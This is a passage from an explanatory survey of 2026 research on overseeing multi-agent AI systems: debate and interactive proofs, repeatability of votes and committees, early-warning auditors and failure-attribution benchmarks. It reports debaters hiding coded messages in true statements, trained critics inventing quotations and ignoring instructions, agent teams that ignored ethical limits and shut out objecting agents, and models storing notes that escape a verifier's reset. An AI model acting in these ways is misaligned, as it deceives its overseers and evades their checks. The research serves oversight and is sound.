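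An argument that needs only 90 of the 100 parts to be true is much more stable. With the same 99% estimates, its conclusion has at least a 90% chance of being true, regardless of how the errors are related. The estimator could defeat the argument only by understating many of the probabilities by a larger amount, which an honest prover could expose.

Without a stable argument, the system may reject a true claim, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false claim. This is a sensible way to fail when the aim is safety, though it could make the method useless for tasks that depend on long chains of steps where every step matters. But the prover needs only one stable argument. For example, a programmer might supply many overlapping tests so that the case for the code does not depend on any single test.

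The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability by how probable each part is given the others. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version that uses the probability of each part alone. The three researchers who found and fixed the error are now co-authors. The proof is about idealised players, so it does not show that training would produce an honest estimator.

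### Checking one system without an opponent

Judged debate requires two systems of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether a judge could manage with only one system, which might be dishonest. They build on interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier by answering its questions. Computer scientists have studied such proofs since the 1980s, but the standard results assume a fully specified calculation. Many tasks for AI systems also depend on human judgement or on facts in a database. The theory treats each of these as an oracle, a source that the verifier can consult but cannot look inside.

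No such method can work for every task. If the answer depends on every one of a million human judgements being right, the verifier has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore consider tasks whose answer stays the same when a small share of the judgements change. To defend a false answer, a dishonest prover has to misreport more than that share, so random checks will probably catch it. If that share is 5%, 59 random checks will find at least one false judgement over 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁹), whether there are a thousand judgements or a million.

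Random checks alone are not enough, because the prover could invent its answers after learning what the verifier will ask. Chen and colleagues have the prover first send a checksum, a short summary that restricts its later answers. They also show that a single query can be enough when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, meaning its answers follow a simple algebraic formula.

A verifier who controls the AI system can use a simpler method. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes saving the model's state, asking one question, then restoring the saved state before asking the next. The model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first. In a test with a small program that recognises handwritten digits, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, while the largest calculation contained about 67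 million steps. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier does not reset.

Neither method allows for a human verifier who makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks whether a conference schedule has conflicts. Suppose the schedule violates one of its ten requirements. If the organiser makes 20 checks without error, each of a requirement chosen at random, the bad schedule passes only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). But if the organiser wrongly finds a conflict in 2% of checks, a good schedule passes only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Extra checks therefore make false approvals rarer but false rejections more common.

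These results imply that random checks can replace an opponent when a false answer requires many false statements. An opponent is more valuable when a single fact decides the question. In the deposit case, the answer might rest on a thousand statements about the law, of which only one, that the statute is still in force, is false. Fifty-nine random checks would miss that statement 94% of the time, whereas an opponent who knew about the repeal could point it out.

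The methods also fail differently. If a few wrong judgements can change the answer, the single-prover checks may approve a false claim. When an argument is unstable, prover-estimator debate may reject a true claim, but an honest estimator protects the judge against false claims. An honest opponent that is about as capable as the prover can therefore make the system safer.

### A checkable answer from unpredictable debaters

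Of the three properties, judged debate mainly helps with auditability, and only with part of it. When a debate narrows to a question about a library's version, an auditor can repeat the judge's check and see why the claim succeeded or failed. But the auditor does not learn how either model arrived at its position. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency".

An accurate transcript may also carry information the judge never asked for. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater usually has several honest ways to win. For example, it could choose between a statute and a court ruling, or decide which to mention first. If these choices follow a code, ten two-way choices can convey any of 1,024 (2¹⁰) messages, even when every statement is true and the verdict is correct.

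Holland and colleagues demonstrate this in a mathematical model of debate in which one side reports probabilities and the other challenges inaccurate ones. The reporting side can shift each figure slightly without much risk of losing. The total information disclosed through these shifts can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and doubling their size roughly quadruples the total, until there is nothing left to reveal. Having the opponent look for persistent shifts over several rounds limits this method, but they do not claim that it prevents every hidden message. The problem is theoretical so far, but it means a correct verdict is not evidence that the debaters had no other purpose.

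Judged debate does little to make AI systems more predictable. In the DeepMind experiments, one version of the critic was told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. By late in training, it rarely confirmed them and had learned to nitpick like a critic told to attack. Solvers told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore their instructions and solve the problems. The rewards were a better guide to the models' behaviour than the instructions were, but nobody could have predicted particular tactics, such as inventing quotations, from the rewards alone.

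Debate has a mixed effect on correctability. A critic can stop a wrong answer before anyone uses it, and better verdicts can help developers train a model to make fewer mistakes. But the debate itself may also need repair, and one repair can create another problem. For example, limiting the critic to 150 words stopped it from overwhelming the judge, but may leave it unable to explain a subtle error.

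## Can the behaviour of the whole be foreseen?

An operator may want to know whether a composite system will give the same result again for the same input, and whether tests of its components predict how they will behave together.

### Voting steadies repeated runs

Suppose a model labels the deposit clause "unlawful" with probability 0.8 each time the advice service queries it, and "lawful" otherwise. Two runs both return "unlawful" 64% of the time (0.8²) and both return "lawful" 4% of the time (0.2²), so they match 68% of the time. If the service queries five copies separately and takes a majority vote, the result is "unlawful" 94.2% of the time, so two runs of the vote match 89% of the time (0.942² + 0.058²).

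Shared misconceptions do not remove this gain in predictability. Five copies of one model may all make the same mistake about deposit law, but the chance variation in their answers to one clause can still be independent. If the model usually gives the wrong answer, the vote will give that answer more consistently than a single copy would.

The gain depends on the components tending towards the same answer. Suppose two models always output "unlawful", two always output "lawful", and the fifth outputs "unlawful" 80% of the time. The fifth model's output then determines every majority vote, so two runs give the same result only 68% of the time.

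Voting also helps less when the question is reworded, because every copy receives the new wording. If a rewording lowers each copy's chance of answering "unlawful" from 60% to 40%, the chance of that answer winning a five-way vote falls from 68% to 32%.

### How repeatable is one agent?

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times per model. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same request, so any difference among the 1,140 runs came from the models. The models ran at temperature 1.0, a common default that lets a model sometimes choose a less probable word.

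The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order. The average similarity of two sequences was 0.87, about the score of two eight-step runs that differ in one step. The details given to the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less similar, at 0.69. Vague requests made these details less consistent. When runs differed, the first difference occurred in the first two steps 60% of the time.

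Agents that used tools in the same order each time were right more often. The more consistent combinations of model and task had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Easy tasks may produce both consistency and success, so forcing an agent to be consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate. Variation in the details had no clear link with success.

Newer models can also reach different conclusions when they repeat an analysis. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed the same simulated data three times. All three conclusions matched in 70% to 85% of cases for the recent models Opus, Sol and Terra. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, they matched in 45% of cases under one condition and 15% under another.

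At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next word, but in practice an agent is still not fully repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs and found that a system's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run an evaluator used. The variation persisted at temperature 0.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so hardware that adds them in a different order can get a slightly different total. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found that in two open models these differences either vanished in the early layers or grew rapidly. They mattered most when the two leading candidates for the next word were nearly tied.

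### Committees that drift apart

When agents discuss a question, a change in one agent's wording becomes part of what the others read. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested whether discussion shrinks or enlarges small differences. Committees of five agents discussed policy questions for 20 rounds. The 12 questions, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, each offered three options. In every round, each agent read the committee's current preferences and up to 15 earlier arguments, then wrote its own argument and divided its preference among the options.

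To measure divergence, the researchers averaged the five agents' preferences in each round, which gave one point per run. They then calculated *D*(*t*), the average distance between the points of every pair of runs in round *t*, and fitted an exponential curve to rounds 3 to 20:

*D*(*t*) ∝ *e*^(*λt*).

If *λ* is positive, the runs move apart. At *λ* = 0.05, the distance between them grows by about 5% per round.

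The clearest evidence comes from committees built from copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, run on one machine with all randomness switched off. Repeating a run with the same text produced an identical transcript. The researchers also prepared 20 versions of each scenario (the original, ten rewordings and nine formatting changes) and checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options. In nearly all the scenarios, committees given different versions diverged over the rounds, and they often recommended different options.

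Removing randomness cannot prevent this, because it guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input. A small change in the scenario's wording may lead one agent to phrase its argument differently. The other four read that argument, and their replies carry the difference into the next round.

When the agents instead judged each version once and separately, their joint recommendation changed less from version to version in most scenarios. So some of the sensitivity existed before any discussion, and discussion tended to increase it. But the committees had 20 rounds and the separate agents had one, so part of the increase may come from the extra rounds, since a lone agent that reconsidered its answer 20 times might also drift.

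Shimao and colleagues also ran committees of commercial models at temperature 0, giving each the same prompts about 20 times. The table shows the results for one health scenario. The last column follows from *λ*.

| Committee | *λ* | Growth in distance, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no assigned roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
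| Different models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles to copies of one model increased the divergence, and so did using different models without roles. Doing both did not increase it further. In the other scenarios, committees of one model without roles usually diverged least, but they still often diverged.

The chair, who had to draw the arguments together, mattered more than the other roles. Removing the chair's instructions reduced *λ* in all five scenarios tested, most clearly in two. Shortening the committee's memory from 15 earlier arguments to three also reduced *λ* in all four scenarios tested. This fits the idea that differences grow because agents keep responding to old arguments.

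*λ* measures how fast runs separate, not how far apart they are, so a committee whose runs start far apart and stay there would score zero. With commercial models, new random variation can also enter at every call, so the distance between runs may grow just because that variation accumulates. Shimao and colleagues accept that these runs are weaker evidence of amplification than the tests without randomness. Debates on policy questions may also be unusually sensitive to small changes because the questions have no agreed right answer. A debate about a clause that the statute plainly forbids would probably vary less between runs.

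There is also a theoretical reason to expect discussion to reduce repeatability somewhat. Under Choi and colleagues' theorem, discussion leaves the agents' average belief unchanged. Suppose the five copies discuss the deposit clause until they all agree, and the average chance of "unlawful" stays at 80%. The group then ends on "unlawful" in 80% of runs, and two runs agree 68% of the time. This is the same rate as for one copy, so the discussion has removed the whole gain from voting.

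### The words at which a run can branch

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for where a committee is easiest to divert. They had five agents discuss health financing for 20 rounds, using the same small model, again without randomness. For each token, they recorded the margin, which is the chosen token's lead in score over the runner-up. They then returned to selected tokens, slightly altered the model's internal numbers in a late layer, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

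The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials at tokens with a narrow margin and in none of the 2,560 trials at tokens with a wide margin. One trial in eight was a control with no alteration, so real alterations at narrow margins changed the text about 13% of the time. In a separate test, alterations designed to narrow the margin changed the text 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for those designed to widen it.

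Most changed words probably make no difference to a committee's decision. The researchers followed 15 of the changed runs to the end. The later text differed in all of them, but the agents' preferences or decision changed in only four, and the final decision changed in three.

These rates do not show how often committees branch in ordinary use. The researchers chose which tokens to disturb and how strongly, and their largest alterations were as big as the internal state they altered. The study does not measure how often rounding errors or small edits have a comparable effect. The researchers also selected the 15 runs because the text had already changed. A lone agent also has this weakness, because a changed word in its reasoning stays in its context and can affect what it writes next.

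The margin may still be useful to an auditor. If the operator records it, the auditor can replay a run from the choices with the smallest margins and check whether the decision changes. Recording the margin requires access to the model's scores, which an operator using a commercial model may not have.

### When messages make agents steadier

Communication can also stabilise how agents interact. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for ten rounds each. Both agents chose between two actions in every round. In half of the 19,200 matches, they first exchanged non-binding, one-sentence messages.

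Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages clearly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and clearly increased it in five.

This is evidence against the view that interaction always makes agents erratic. However, the study measures whether an agent keeps to one action within a match, not whether a second match would go the same way. An agent that alternates regularly counts as completely unstable, even though an observer could predict every move. Without messages, 91.5% of the agents using Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions in every round, so much of the reduction in measured instability came from replacing one regular pattern with another.

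The two sets of results are compatible. A debate may look steady because its agents always agree by the last round, yet they may agree on "lawful" one day and "unlawful" the next.

### Do tests of the components foretell the whole?

Testing components separately cannot guarantee how a group of them will behave. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this by constructing pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. The proof does not show that such pairs are common.

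*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 business tasks. Ten tasks were to write consulting proposals, for example to increase a bank's profits, and two were to write software. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met the business goals better than the single agents but followed Anthropic's published ethical standards less closely. On the consulting tasks, the teams' ethics score was 0.48 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical, though by a smaller margin.

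The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore ethical limits that a single agent considered when given the whole task. Some agents did object, but the agents they worked with stopped emailing them.

The gap also varied by model and task. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and almost disappeared on software for treating sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 on software for recommending news. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no general gap. A developer who had tested only single agents could not have known which teams would behave worse, and a test of the Opus 4.1 teams would have poorly predicted how most of the Opus 4.5 teams behaved. *MAEBE* (2025) similarly found that single models' answers to moral dilemmas did not generally predict the answers of groups, which tended to take more extreme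 positions.

Component tests work better when they reproduce the conditions the component will face in the group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Each agent saw how many accounts it followed and how many of them had shared the post. The study first measured a single agent's response by asking the model 200 times for each combination of these two numbers.

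Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability that an agent shares the post when *j* of the *k* accounts it follows have done so. The agent decides again each time this number rises, so the probability that it has shared by the time *m* accounts have is

1 − ∏(1 − *f*(*j*, *k*)), where the product runs from *j* = 1 to *m*.

If the agent's probabilities of sharing a post at its first three decisions are 10%, 30% and 60%, the probability that it has shared the post by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 75%. Baumann and Starnini put the measured responses into a standard model of how behaviour spreads through networks. The model predicted fairly accurately how far each post would spread and how many initial sharers the post needed to reach most of the network.

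The forecasts failed when the researchers ignored how many accounts each agent followed. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it. When the proportion was the same but the numbers were 20 of 100, the agent shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. On the most uneven network, forecasts based on averaged responses missed the final proportion of agents that shared a post by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points.

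These agents had no memory and answered only yes or no, so Baumann and Starnini expected the detailed forecast to work. Agents in an orchestrated team read and write free text, and no tester could try every possible message. But the advice service could at least test its statute agent on instructions the orchestrator has written, instead of an engineer's tidy questions.

An observer can also forecast a group's behaviour from what it did earlier. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted a simple rule for how agents change their opinions in response to their neighbours. The rule predicted the agents' next opinions with 75% to 86% accuracy, and whole runs from their starting point with 61% to 77%, on a score that weights rare and common outcomes equally. It did nearly as well on new questions. However, *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) warns that a rule that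 predicts individual agents better does not necessarily predict the group's average opinion better. New models may be harder to handle than new questions, since the equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to team results gave the wrong arrangement for all three newer models.

### Catching a failure during a run

An operator may be able to stop a failing run early even if nobody could have foreseen the failure before the run started. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to audit teams of agents while they work. After each step, the auditor reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names the mistaken step and the agent responsible. It looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, could have made the failed run succeed.

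The training data came from about 2,300 runs on mathematics, programming and general tasks such as web research. Some failures occurred naturally, and several AI judges had to agree on where each began. The researchers created others by inserting a mistake into a successful run and letting the agents continue. They first trained the auditor on pairs of records, one ending just before the mistake and the other just after it, to teach it what had changed. They then rewarded it for a correct verdict and for naming the right step and agent.

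On runs it was not trained on, the auditor identified the exact step in 59.5% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.4% of good runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, did so in 54.0% of failures but raised false alarms in 43.2% of good runs. If 100 of 1,000 runs contained a decisive error, then at these rates the trained auditor would interrupt about 22 of the 900 good runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 389.

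The false-alarm rate may be higher in real use, where agents often make a mistake and recover. Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained invalid tool calls or strayed from their goals, so the successful runs in the test were unusually clean. The auditor was also less accurate on general tasks, where it scored 48.7, than on mathematics and programming, where it scored over 77. The score reflects both missed errors and wrongly placed alarms, and 100 is perfect.

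On Who&When, a separate collection of failed runs, the auditor named the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. The reported percentages can't all come from the same number of runs. For example, 57.7% fits 15 of 26, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 37.2% fits 16 of 43. Each auditor's score may cover only the runs in which it raised an alarm, which would make the comparison less informative.

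AgentForesight detects an error after an agent has made it, rather than predicting it. This is early enough to stop other agents from building on a misread statute, but too late if the mistake was emailing the tenant.

### Which arrangement can an operator foresee?

The behaviour of an ensemble is the easiest to foresee. Its vote is a fixed calculation on separate answers, so anyone who has tested all the components on the same questions can work out the result. The vote also tends to be more repeatable than the components' individual answers, unless the components are closely divided. Multi-agent debate is probably less repeatable than a vote, and testing a component on its own doesn't show how it responds to other agents' messages.

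An orchestrated team's overall success rate can be easier to predict than its success on a particular task. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran a centrally coordinated system three times on the same database tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93% of the tasks either passed every time or failed every time, compared with 78% to 79% for two other models. Each model's overall pass rate varied little between runs. But Shen and colleagues' results suggest that tests of a single agent do not reliably predict how a team will behave.

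There is less direct evidence about judged debate. Either debater may argue differently on a second run, and the judge may decide differently. During training, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues asked the judge several times and took a vote. This makes the verdict on a given transcript more consistent, but the debate itself can still vary between runs.

A fair test would run all four arrangements and a single model, using the same models and the same amount of computation. The advice service could take 100 lease clauses with answers verified by a lawyer, write each in five ways, and run every version ten times, for 5,000 runs per arrangement. It would count how often two runs on the same clause agree when the wording is the same and when it differs. Before running the assembled systems, the testers would also record their predictions based on the component tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent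 Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system over many rounds under realistic conditions, because some failures take time to develop. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) compares traces from repeated runs to find the step where they diverge.

The testers would also need to know how much an unchanged system's results vary from run to run. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), researchers removed one agent at a time from a system that ranks possible diagnoses. The removed agents ran after the ranking was complete and could not affect it, but accuracy still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points because the ranking agent gave different answers when it ran again. A tester who compared single runs might have concluded that one of the removed agents was lowering accuracy. Even 5,000 runs could miss rare joint behaviour of the kind seen in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

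## Can a failure be traced to the component that caused it?

To know what to repair after a composite system fails, someone has to identify which component caused the failure and at which step in its work. Researchers call this failure attribution.

### One failure, several culprits

Suppose the advice service needs a program that calculates how much of a deposit a landlord may keep. The request states that the landlord may never keep more than one month's rent. Three agents do the work in turn:

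1. The planner writes a plan but leaves out the one-month limit.
2. The coder writes a program that follows the plan exactly.
3. The reviewer checks the program against the plan and approves it.

The program then tells a tenant that her landlord may keep two months' rent. The planner made the first mistake, but the reviewer was supposed to catch mistakes and would have caught this one by reading the request. The coder did nothing wrong if it saw only the plan, though perhaps it should have flagged the error if it had also seen the request. If the service's engineers never gave the reviewer the request, the fault lies in their design rather than in any agent.

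Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made the question more precise with a counterfactual test. Let *Z* be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that succeeds. Take a failed run *τ*, replace one agent's mistake with a correct action, keep the earlier steps and let the later ones adjust. If *τ*′ is the new run, the mistake was a decisive error when

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0.

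By this test, the planner and the reviewer both made decisive errors, since correcting either would have put the limit into the program. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, so they would blame the planner. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead choose the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. They treat a mistake as recoverable while a later agent still has the job of catching it, so they would blame the reviewer. Both rules are defensible, but a benchmark built on one would mark the other's answer wrong. The second rule is also hard to apply literally, because there is always a chance that a language model will notice a mistake at the last moment, so annotators have to judge what each agent should have caught.

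Some failures need more than one repair. If the team had no reviewer and the coder had also confused weekly with monthly rent, restoring the limit alone would not have fixed the program. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore looks for every smallest set of corrections that would make a run succeed, instead of a single cause.

### From output logs to full records

The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents, all but one assembled by a program. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. Zhang and colleagues then tested language models on the logs in three ways. The models read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half they judged to contain the error. The best accuracy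 was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On failures from the one hand-designed team, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

These logs contained what the agents wrote but not everything they had read. In the deposit example, an auditor with such a log could not tell whether the coder had seen the one-month limit. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When are impossible to attribute reliably for this reason. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with each agent's full input, its instructions and the results from its tools. It also includes the software needed to rerun the systems.

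The table shows how often an AI auditor that could look up parts of the record was right.

| What the auditor could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The auditor knew the correct answer to each task. Without those answers, accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent responsible for the failure and 26.1% for identifying the step.

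Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In runs of Magentic-One, a team with a central orchestrator, the auditor found 52% of the decisive errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) offers the explanation that a local error can spread through later rounds until its origin is hidden. The planner's omission is an error of this kind, because everything after it looks consistent.

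*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports higher accuracy with a method that first removes details irrelevant to the failure. The method identifies the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the decisive step in 50.0%, the highest step accuracy among these studies. The studies use different test runs, models and labelling rules, so differences between their figures don't reliably measure progress.

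### Testing a suspicion by running it again

An auditor can test a suspected step by correcting it and checking whether the run then succeeds, rather than guessing from the log. *DoVer* (2025) does this by turning each suspicion into a specific edit and replaying the run from that point. But as *Repair or Resample?* (2026) points out, everything after the edit is generated anew and may differ from the original run for reasons other than the edit.

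Suppose the deposit program comes out right in seven of ten reruns with a corrected plan, but also in four of ten with the original plan, because the reviewer sometimes reads the request. The correction then accounts for only three of the seven successes, so the evidence against the planner is weaker than the seven successes alone would suggest. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes this comparison in its score by replaying the agent's original action as a placebo.

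Such tests require many reruns. The team runs in TraceElephant have about 25 candidate steps on average, according to *ReCast* (2026). At that average, testing every step of one failed run with ten corrected and ten placebo reruns would take 500 reruns. The auditor must also be able to restore the environment to its state before the step, which is impossible if the step emailed a real tenant.

### High scores without checking

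The benchmarks have weaknesses. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines whether an auditor can score well without comparing the faulty step with the rest of the run. Researchers built Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, by inserting an error at a known step in each run. A simple classifier that read the reasoning at one step at a time found the error in all 311 runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found it in 58.8% of them. Since the classifier could not compare steps, the inserted errors must have left recognisable traces in the wording.

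ALFAgent also stopped recording its reasoning after the inserted error, so a rule that always picked the last step with recorded reasoning as the error was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these labels scored at least as well. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of models without this training fell by at most nine. A developer choosing an auditor by its benchmark score would have picked one of the trained models.

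On AFTraj, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read only the current turn each found 50.3% of the errors. On natural failures alone, GPT-4.1 found 54.5% and the classifier 20.0%. The natural failures came mostly from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the gap. Still, results on inserted errors are weak evidence of how an auditor will handle natural ones. The same caution applies to the early-warning auditor that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained partly on inserted errors.

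The choice of score can also hide poor performance. On the Aegis benchmark, the task is to identify every faulty agent in a conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on a measure that gives partial credit, while blaming every agent scored 49.2%. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a failure often has several valid explanations. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts separately read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to search the web first would blame a different step from one who thought it reasonable to start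 by writing code.

Some of this disagreement may come from how strict each expert was, because they could mark as many steps as they liked and had no common rule for what counted as a cause. TraceElephant's annotators had a common rule, and their separate labels reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a stated rule probably removes some of the ambiguity.

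MP-Bench keeps the experts' disagreement by ranking steps according to how many of them marked each one. It scores an auditor by how closely its ranking matches, with 1 as a perfect score. On the hand-built team's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random ranking scored 0.13. On the shorter runs of automatically assembled teams, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks, not the models, were to blame for the poor results. That conclusion is too strong, because a ranking earns credit for near misses and 0.44 is well short of a perfect score. But an engineer can use a short list of likely causes even when the top one is wrong.

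Using different models as auditors also worked better than asking one model repeatedly. On the hand-built team's runs, two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each asked once, had a combined score of 0.496, compared with 0.44 for the best single model asked three times.

Asking a narrower question also helps. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cancels a flight reservation. If the auditor asks why the agent was allowed to cancel, the answer is an airline policy, but if the question is where the reservation number came from, the answer is the customer's message. Liu and colleagues wrote 1,396 questions of this kind, and two reviewers who checked the proposed answers agreed on 97.2% of those they both saw. This suggests that people can largely agree when the question is specific, although checking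 an answer is easier than finding one. The researchers' system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best commercial model they tested.

### Letting the agents vote on the culprit

The agents that did the work may have information an outside auditor would miss. The coder in the deposit example, for instance, has its own record of what it received. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the agents investigate their own failures. A separate model first lists every component that could be at fault, including equipment and people. Each agent then reviews its part in the run and votes privately on which component or components were at fault, and the system combines the votes.

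The researchers compared private voting with a single AI evaluator, using three models, on failures from Who&When and on faults they had inserted into two specialised systems. One provides robot-assisted walking therapy for children, and the other is a team of twelve trading agents. Private voting beat the single evaluator in all nine combinations of model and test, by up to 50 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant in eight.

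The full design also had the agents read one another's assessments and question one another before they voted. Reading the assessments made them converge on the same component, often the wrong one. Questioning broke up this agreement but did not restore the accuracy of independent votes, and it allowed each agent up to eight more model calls. Debates produce the same loss of independence. Here, engineers who relied on a wrong unanimous verdict would repair the wrong component.

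The comparison somewhat favours the vote, because the single evaluator read the whole record once while every agent did its own review. A fairer comparison would use several outside evaluators voting separately. The method also relies on the agents reporting honestly, and an agent that concealed something during the run could conceal it again in the vote.

### What an audit needs on record

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, sets out five conditions for a defensible audit. The table applies them to the deposit program.

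| Condition | The auditor's question | What the record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The full plan, program and review |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Rejected drafts, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Which documents the reviewer opened |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Who gave each agent its instructions |
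| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

A single missing log field can make a rule impossible to check. If the service requires reviewers to read the original request, but the log doesn't record which documents they open, nobody can tell from the log whether they complied. More entries of the same kind would not help.

Evidence integrity supports the other four conditions, because someone could alter even a complete record afterwards. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system allows new entries but no deletions or reordering. At the third, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an entry breaks the links that follow. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without trusting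 the system that produced it.

The researchers found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects. The projects therefore lacked some basic protections that a trustworthy record depends on, but this finding does not measure how complete their logs were. In a separate test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A delay that short is a poor reason to go without such records, but privacy is a better one, because a full record of the advice service's work would contain tenants' letters and leases.

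Responsibility attribution in this sense means recovering the chain of instructions from the user to the final action. A perfect chain for the deposit program would list the planner, the coder and the reviewer in order, but it would not show which of them caused the failure.

### When only the final text survives

Sometimes an auditor has the output but no record of how it was produced, for example because someone pasted it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking the text as the agents write it. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text, calculates which key best fits the words at each point, and looks for places where the best fit changes. The researchers report that this method accurately identified which agent wrote each passage, even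 after they removed the agents' names and corrupted the boundaries between passages.

The agents have to cooperate, and their operator needs access to the model's scores for each word, which a commercial model may not provide. The method also identifies the agent that wrote the text, which may not be the agent that caused the failure. In the deposit example, the surviving text is the program, and its marks would lead the auditor to the coder, which had only followed the plan. If an orchestrator rewrites everything before delivery, probably only its own marks remain.

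### Auditors that repeat what they read

When agents belong to different companies, an auditor may receive only the reports the agents file. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents, each responsible for one stage between raw materials and the shop. The experiment introduced a defect at one of the first five stages. Each agent reported what it had seen, and an agent that raised an alarm also named the stage it suspected. A different model then read the reports and decided where the defect had started.

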